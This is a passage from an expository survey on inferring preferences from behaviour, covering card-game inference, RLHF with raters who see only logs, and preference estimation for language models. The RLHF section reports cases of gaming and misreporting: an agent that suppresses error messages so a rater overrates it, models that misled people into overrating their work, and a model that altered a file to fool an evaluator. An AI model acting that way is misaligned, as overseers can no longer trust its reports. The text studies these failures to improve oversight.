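where $\xi$ is a course of behaviour by the robot. When someone switches a robot off, her other option was to do nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing stands for it carrying on. The robot can conclude that she would rather it stopped.

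The options a person rejected can be as informative as the one she chose. A person who tells a robot "Do not go into the water" probably does not want it to stay still, even though staying still would obey the instruction, because she could have told it to do that instead. Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer rarely sees all the options and may guess them wrongly, which can make the inferred reward worse.

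The grounding function describes what each option leads to, and the formula also assumes that the person knows this. That assumption matters more for the card game. If the observer grounds "draw from deck B" in the deck's true odds, he will read Player 1's mistake as a taste for risk. He could ground it in her beliefs instead, but he would first have to find out what they were.

The same approach can use normative statements, in which people say what they ought to have done. Suppose that, after learning the odds, a player says that drawing from B was a mistake. If the observer thinks someone like Player 1 would say this with probability 80% and someone like Player 2 with probability 20%, and thought the two explanations equally likely before, the odds are now four to one that the player was misinformed. More cards from the original game would have left the odds even.

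The observer has to choose the 80% and 20% herself, based on how far she trusts people's verdicts on their own behaviour, because she can't get them from the player's choices. A player who was embarrassed about losing might call a deliberate gamble a mistake. The axioms that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed raise the same issue. But a reader can see these two numbers and replace them with others, which is harder to do with an assumption built into the choice of model.

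### The Iowa player under each method

Each of these methods can go beyond the choices in the card game only by making an assumption that some real player might break.

| Method | What it learns | What it assumes about the player | Whom it could misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Bayesian inference (Evans and colleagues) | Utilities, initial beliefs, discounting and noise | She learns from the cards by Bayes' rule, and the prior gives each taste and belief a sensible weight | A player who learns slowly from losses |
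| Theory of mind with full knowledge (*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*) | Goals and the state of the world | She knows what the decks pay | Player 1 |
| Beliefs from known goals (Reddy and colleagues) | Beliefs about the odds, then utilities | Her goal in the training games is known, and her beliefs stay the same | A player whose beliefs change as she plays |
| Learned planner, some rewards known (Shah and colleagues) | The planner, then rewards | She makes the same kinds of mistake in every game | A player with a bias peculiar to this game |
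| Learned planner, rational start (Shah and colleagues) | The planner and rewards together | She usually chooses well | Player 1, who usually picks a losing deck |
| Bootstrapped return (Marklund and Van Roy) | Rewards and expected futures | She compares runs by her real goals, given what she expects to follow | A player who judges runs by something she does not care about |
| Reward-rational choice (Jeon and colleagues) | Rewards, from many kinds of signal | She knows what her options lead to, and the observer knows which options she considered | Player 1, if the observer uses the true odds |

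## Human feedback and AI agents: two cases with hidden information

Developers of AI systems infer what people want from the responses raters prefer, and researchers infer an AI system's preferences from its actions. Both face the card-game observer's problem, because a rater or an AI system may be wrong about what they are choosing.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Finally, the developers train the language model to earn high scores without changing too much.

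The records of these comparisons usually contain the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, and often the time. They don't show what the rater thought each response had done. Developers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that a change in the rater's own state could also explain it.

### When the rater sees only a log

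If raters see everything that happened, then under the softmax rule their chance of preferring one run of behaviour to another depends on the difference between the runs' returns (total rewards). If $\beta$ is also known, unlimited comparisons reveal every such difference, and therefore the return function $G$ up to an added constant that affects no decision.

Raters often see much less than the AI does. Someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that such a rater forms beliefs about the hidden part and prefers the run with the higher expected return under those beliefs.

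In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 to the rater, a working CUDA installation is worth 10, and a failed attempt is worth −5. The agent can log any errors or use a command that suppresses them. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so we give them an extra penalty of 1. She reads only the log, and a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Let $h$ be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees that log.

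If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's three options have these values:

| After installing the drivers | True value | Value to a rater with h = 0.5 | Value to a rater with h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Hiding errors looks best to the first rater because she values the log left by a hidden failure at $1 - 6 \times 0.5 = -2$, although the failure is really worth −5. Anyone who fitted a reward model on the assumption that she saw everything would conclude that she likes what the agent did. Lang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour deceptive inflation. The agent scores better because the rater overestimates its performance, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

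Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once $h$ exceeds 5/6, but the rater's suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. Stopping after installing the drivers is then the best choice, since an attempt with errors logged is worth −2.5 on average. But if the agent stops there, the second rater suspects a hidden failure and values the log at −4.4. Training on her feedback would teach the agent to attempt the installation with errors logged, even though it usually fails. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

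They prove that if a given state always produces the same observation, and standard training prefers a policy that is not truly the best over one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

### What knowing the rater's beliefs adds

Suppose the developers knew exactly what the rater believed after reading each log. They could put her beliefs in a matrix $B$, with a row for each log and a column for each run. Her choices then depend on the return function only through $BG$, the expected return she attaches to each log. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function $\tilde G$ predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

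$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here $c$ is a constant. The change $G'$ must average to zero under the rater's beliefs after every log (it lies in $\ker B$), and some change to the rewards of individual states must produce it (it lies in $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$). The changes that meet both conditions form a linear subspace, because adding two of them or multiplying one by any number gives another. Lang and colleagues call this subspace the ambiguity.

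The CUDA example has such an ambiguity, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers both possibilities equally likely when she sees that log. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but a reward of 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success without suppression has the same average, so it predicts the same feedback. An agent trained on this reward function would expect 53 from suppressing errors and −46.5 from logging them, so it would suppress them. This reduces the true value by only 0.5 here, but in other examples the ambiguity allows arbitrarily large regret.

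The ambiguity vanishes when zero is the only change that meets both conditions. This happens if the rater sees everything, but it can also happen when some runs look alike to the rater. In a second example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy. The NumPy installer reports only errors, so the log doesn't mention NumPy if the installation succeeds or if the agent never attempts it.

Other logs supply the missing information. In the rater's comparisons, failing to install NumPy is worth 1 less without Python than with it. That difference is the value of Python, so installing Python and stopping must be worth 1 more than doing nothing. If the rater values the ambiguous log at 5.5 and gives a silent success a probability of 0.9, then success must be worth 6, because $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 5.5$.

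Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, with two settings of each. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because an ambiguity remained.

Developers will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred return function that is at most a fixed multiple of it. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results on the discount factor, but the multiple can be large. In the NumPy example, developers who assumed a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.9 would infer that the rater values success at 5.95 instead of 6. If the rater's true probability were 0.01 and they assumed 0.02, they would infer a value of 3.5.

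### Features that a rater can miss

Nobody reading a long log forms a probability for every possible run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present in run $\xi$, let $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ be how strongly the rater thinks it is present when she sees observation $o$, and let $R_\omega$ be how much she likes it. The true value of the run and the score she gives are then

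$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

In one example, a rater scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. She never thinks she is looking at a flaw, so her scores give no evidence of how she feels about flaws, and even a reward function that favours them fits her scores perfectly.

Having her also rate code in which she notices a flaw solves the problem. Suppose she gives 3 to the code with the hidden flaw and −7 to code that seems identical apart from a visible flaw. The visible flaw must therefore lower her score by 10. If the developers know that she missed the hidden flaw, they can correct the first score from 3 to −7.

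In general, the rater's feedback determines the return function if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believes she sees across all her observations. Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. In another example, a child scores stories according to four features. Four suitable stories are enough to work out her tastes, and three are enough if we already know that her feelings about scary stories and moral lessons are exactly opposite.

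Developers also don't know exactly which features a rater uses. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of her beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. Broadening the model helps meet the first requirement, but a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may fail the second. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from a language model's internal representations, but do not test this.

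The cited evidence from language models shows the problem rather than the solution. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, models misled people with limited time or skill into overrating the models' answers and programs. In another 2024 study, a model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe the model had completed a checklist.

Raters who misjudge an agent's abilities can also teach it a worse policy. For example, a rater who expects perfect play may prefer a risky move after which the trained agent will usually lose. Ideally, raters would judge behaviour by the abilities the agent will have after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* treats this as a theoretical standard because nobody can know those abilities in advance.

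### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

When people study an AI system's choices, the hidden beliefs are the system's. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and that the system always takes the action it expects to be best. They also assume that the system has learned exactly what each action does in the environment where the observer watches it. Even then, the observer may not be able to predict what the system will do in other environments.

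One example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise recoveries. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is healthy in two patients out of five. The system has the rates of recovery and of healthy blood pressure after each treatment. Now suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure.

For the two patients in five whose blood pressure was already healthy, the second drug changes nothing. The system's experience does not show how the other three would respond. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models, or sets of beliefs about what causes what, that fit the original data equally well:

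| Recoveries among five patients on the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two with healthy blood pressure already | 1 | 2 |
| Other three, under the first world model | 0 | 2 |
| Other three, under the second world model | 3 | 0 |
| All five, under the first world model | 1 | 4 |
| All five, under the second world model | 4 | 2 |

A system with the first world model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. The observer cannot tell from what she has seen which model the system has.

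She can still put limits on its preferences. Treatment 1 looks worst if none of the other three patients would recover with it and all three would recover with treatment 0. Its recovery rate would then be lower by

$$\frac{2}{5} - \frac{1+3}{5} = -0.4.$$

Treatment 0 looks worst in the opposite case, when its rate minus treatment 1's rate is $1/5 - 5/5 = -0.8$. The system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Since this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

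She could exclude one if fewer patients were in the unknown group. Write $P_d(Y{=}1, z)$ for the share of patients who both recover under treatment $d$ and already have the blood pressure $z$ that the drug produces. When the system has no further information about each patient, Bellot and colleagues' theorem says that she can exclude treatment $d^*$ exactly when some other treatment $d$ satisfies

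$$P_d(Y{=}1, z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

We get the right-hand side by assuming that every patient in the unknown group recovers under $d^*$, and the left-hand side by assuming that none recovers under $d$. Suppose four in five patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that all of them would recover with treatment 1 but only half with treatment 0. Then $0.8 > 0.4 + 0.2$, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0.

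This matters for judging the system's goals as well as for predicting its choices. The system might share the doctor's goal of recovery but choose treatment 0 because it has learned the second world model. A doctor who believed the first model might then suspect that the system was pursuing something else. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether a system regards its decisions as fair or harmful, since those judgements depend on its world model too.

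A small trial with the second drug would settle the question here. The theorem in the previous section about inferring causal models from choices shows how an experimenter can learn more by changing the environment. The bounds matter most when such tests would be too dangerous or too expensive.

### Estimating what language models value

Researchers usually don't know a language model's goal either. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and decision errors together for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games with a partner, each lasting up to five rounds:

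- In a public goods game, players contributed tokens to a fund that benefited both of them.
- In a collective-risk dilemma, they contributed tokens to avoid a possible loss.
- In a common-pool resource dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse.

Every choice also changed an environmental score that did not count towards anyone's earnings. If $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ its partner's and $E$ the environmental score, its utility is

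$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}\,E\right\}.$$

The weight $\theta_a$ measures altruism, and the other three weights measure concern for money, equality and the environment. Five further parameters describe how the model falls short of maximising this utility: how randomly it chooses, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks an action for no reason.

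Preferences and planning can produce the same action. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to each player, so the giver loses 0.4. In a single round, a player who cares only about the two payoffs will contribute if $\theta_a$ is above 0.4. If the partner then copies the player's first contribution in a second round, each token given in the first round brings back another 0.6 in the second. A selfish player who looks ahead will then contribute too if her discount factor is above two-thirds. She differs from the altruist only in the last round, when she stops giving.

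A selfish player who wrongly expected her partner to copy her would also look generous, for much the same reason that a cautious proposer looks fair in Manski's ultimatum game. To avoid this, the researchers had each partner follow a fixed rule, which they stated in the prompt. They acknowledge that with unknown partners, a model's mistaken expectations could be counted as part of its preferences.

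Each language model played the games in a control condition, with no instructions about what to value, and as 24 personas whose prompts described different priorities. Outside the games, the models completed 15 elicitation instruments, ten established and five new. Each instrument is a set of one-off choices, such as dividing money with a stranger or giving some of it to an environmental cause.

The preferences inferred from these one-off choices did not carry over well to the games. With no persona, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as heavily as their own in the one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in the games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games. The difference remained in the final round, when there were no later decisions to plan for, so short-sightedness cannot fully explain it.

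Models fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another, without refitting, at least as accurately as a benchmark that assumed perfect planning and the preferences described in the persona prompt. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and predictions of Muse's public goods choices from its common-pool choices. Models fitted to the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games. Predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental scores were less consistent, and models fitted to the common-pool game always predicted these outcomes worse than the benchmark in the public goods game.

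These results show that the fitted models capture something stable about behaviour across games, but not that the models separate preferences from errors correctly. The researchers transferred both sets of parameters together, so a wrong separation could predict just as well if the preferences and errors offset each other in similar ways in every game. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not establish a unique separation.

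The persona results suggest that a language model's preferences depend heavily on its instructions. Personas meant to ignore their partner had an average altruism of 0.05 in the games, and those meant to care only about their partner's share had 0.93. Other weights matched the instructions less consistently. A persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The instruction may have had less influence there, or the models may have miscalculated how their choices would affect the stock, in ways that the five error parameters do not describe.

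### Language models in the Iowa Gambling Task

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared 120 people with five language models on the Iowa Gambling Task. The models, since overtaken by newer systems, were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers reworded the task and changed the payoffs so that the models could not recall the game from their training data.

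All five models chose the profitable decks significantly more often than people did and learned sooner which decks were profitable. Claude had the highest median score, and o4-mini's scores varied least. In the last ten rounds, people chose decks C and D about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred D, which had rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek preferred C, which had smaller, more frequent ones.

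The researchers then fitted a cognitive model related to PVL-Delta. Compared with people, all five language models had higher learning rates, were more sensitive to the size of outcomes, and followed their learned values more consistently. All except GPT-4o also had higher loss aversion.

This last result does not establish a preference, because the estimate may be unreliable, as with PVL-Delta, and may partly reflect faster learning from penalties. A language model that recognised the game despite the changes would have another reason to avoid decks A and B, since it would already have some information about their payoffs.

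The preferences between decks C and D are also hard to interpret because both decks have the same average. If the cards came in a fixed order, as they do in the standard game, one deck might have looked slightly better during play. A player that follows its learned values very consistently can then choose that deck often enough to appear to strongly prefer it.

Li and colleagues' second experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt. It uses the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players see how many of ten boxes are red and how many are blue, then bet on the colour of the box that hides a coin. Players can see the odds, so they don't have to learn them.

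| Model | Loss aversion in the Iowa task, compared with people | Risk aversion with stated odds, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No clear difference | Higher |
| o4-mini | Higher | Lower |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Higher | Lower |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Higher | Higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Higher | Lower |

Loss aversion and risk aversion are different parameters, but someone who strongly dislikes losses should still bet cautiously when the odds are close, as in the wagers on awareness described earlier. Yet o4-mini and DeepSeek bet about 90% of what they could at every ratio. Either their dislike of losses depends on the task, or the Iowa estimates partly reflect how the models learn.

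Language models are easier to test on this point than people, because a researcher can restart the same model for every game so that nothing carries over from earlier ones. The researcher can label the contents of the decks in half the games and compare the model's choices with and without labels. If its apparent loss aversion changes when the decks are labelled, the original estimate was probably not measuring a stable preference.

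### Stated reasoning and internal activity

Researchers can also ask a language model to write down what it believes before it acts. If a model wrote that its partner would copy it and then contributed tokens, that would suggest planning rather than generosity. The inference works only if the model acts on the belief it states.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) tested this with three models that process images and text. Asking the models to state their beliefs raised their accuracy by 3.8% on average, so the statements had some connection to what they did. But when the models lacked enough evidence and their stated beliefs still included several possible answers, they committed to one anyway between 3% and 68% of the time.

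The models may have failed to turn their beliefs into sensible actions, but an observer who took those statements at face value might conclude that the models disliked gathering more information. Training that rewarded the models' beliefs raised their accuracy by 17.1% on average, while training that rewarded only the outcome slightly lowered it. The link between what a model says it believes and what it does therefore depends partly on its training, and an observer would have to check that link for each model.

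Stated preferences have similar problems. Abels and colleagues cite several recent studies in which language models' choices changed with the order of the options or how researchers asked, and in which the models' stated preferences did not reliably predict their behavior.

A model's internal activity could in principle provide better evidence. In the medical example, a researcher who could see how many recoveries the system expected among patients on the second drug would know which treatment it would choose. For this reason, Bellot and colleagues argue that their results support efforts to infer world models. The same access would let raters find out whether an agent had hidden a failed installation.

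To use such a reading, a researcher must first find the part of the system that represents the expected recoveries. Armstrong's example of the swapped labels shows why a diagram of the system isn't enough for this. Lang and colleagues add that someone would have to translate the model's concepts into human ones, and they describe extracting a model's hidden knowledge as an unsolved problem. The researcher could test her reading by using it to predict the system's choices after changes that are safe to try, such as a different dose of a familiar drug, but she would have to assume that it remained accurate for changes she could not test.
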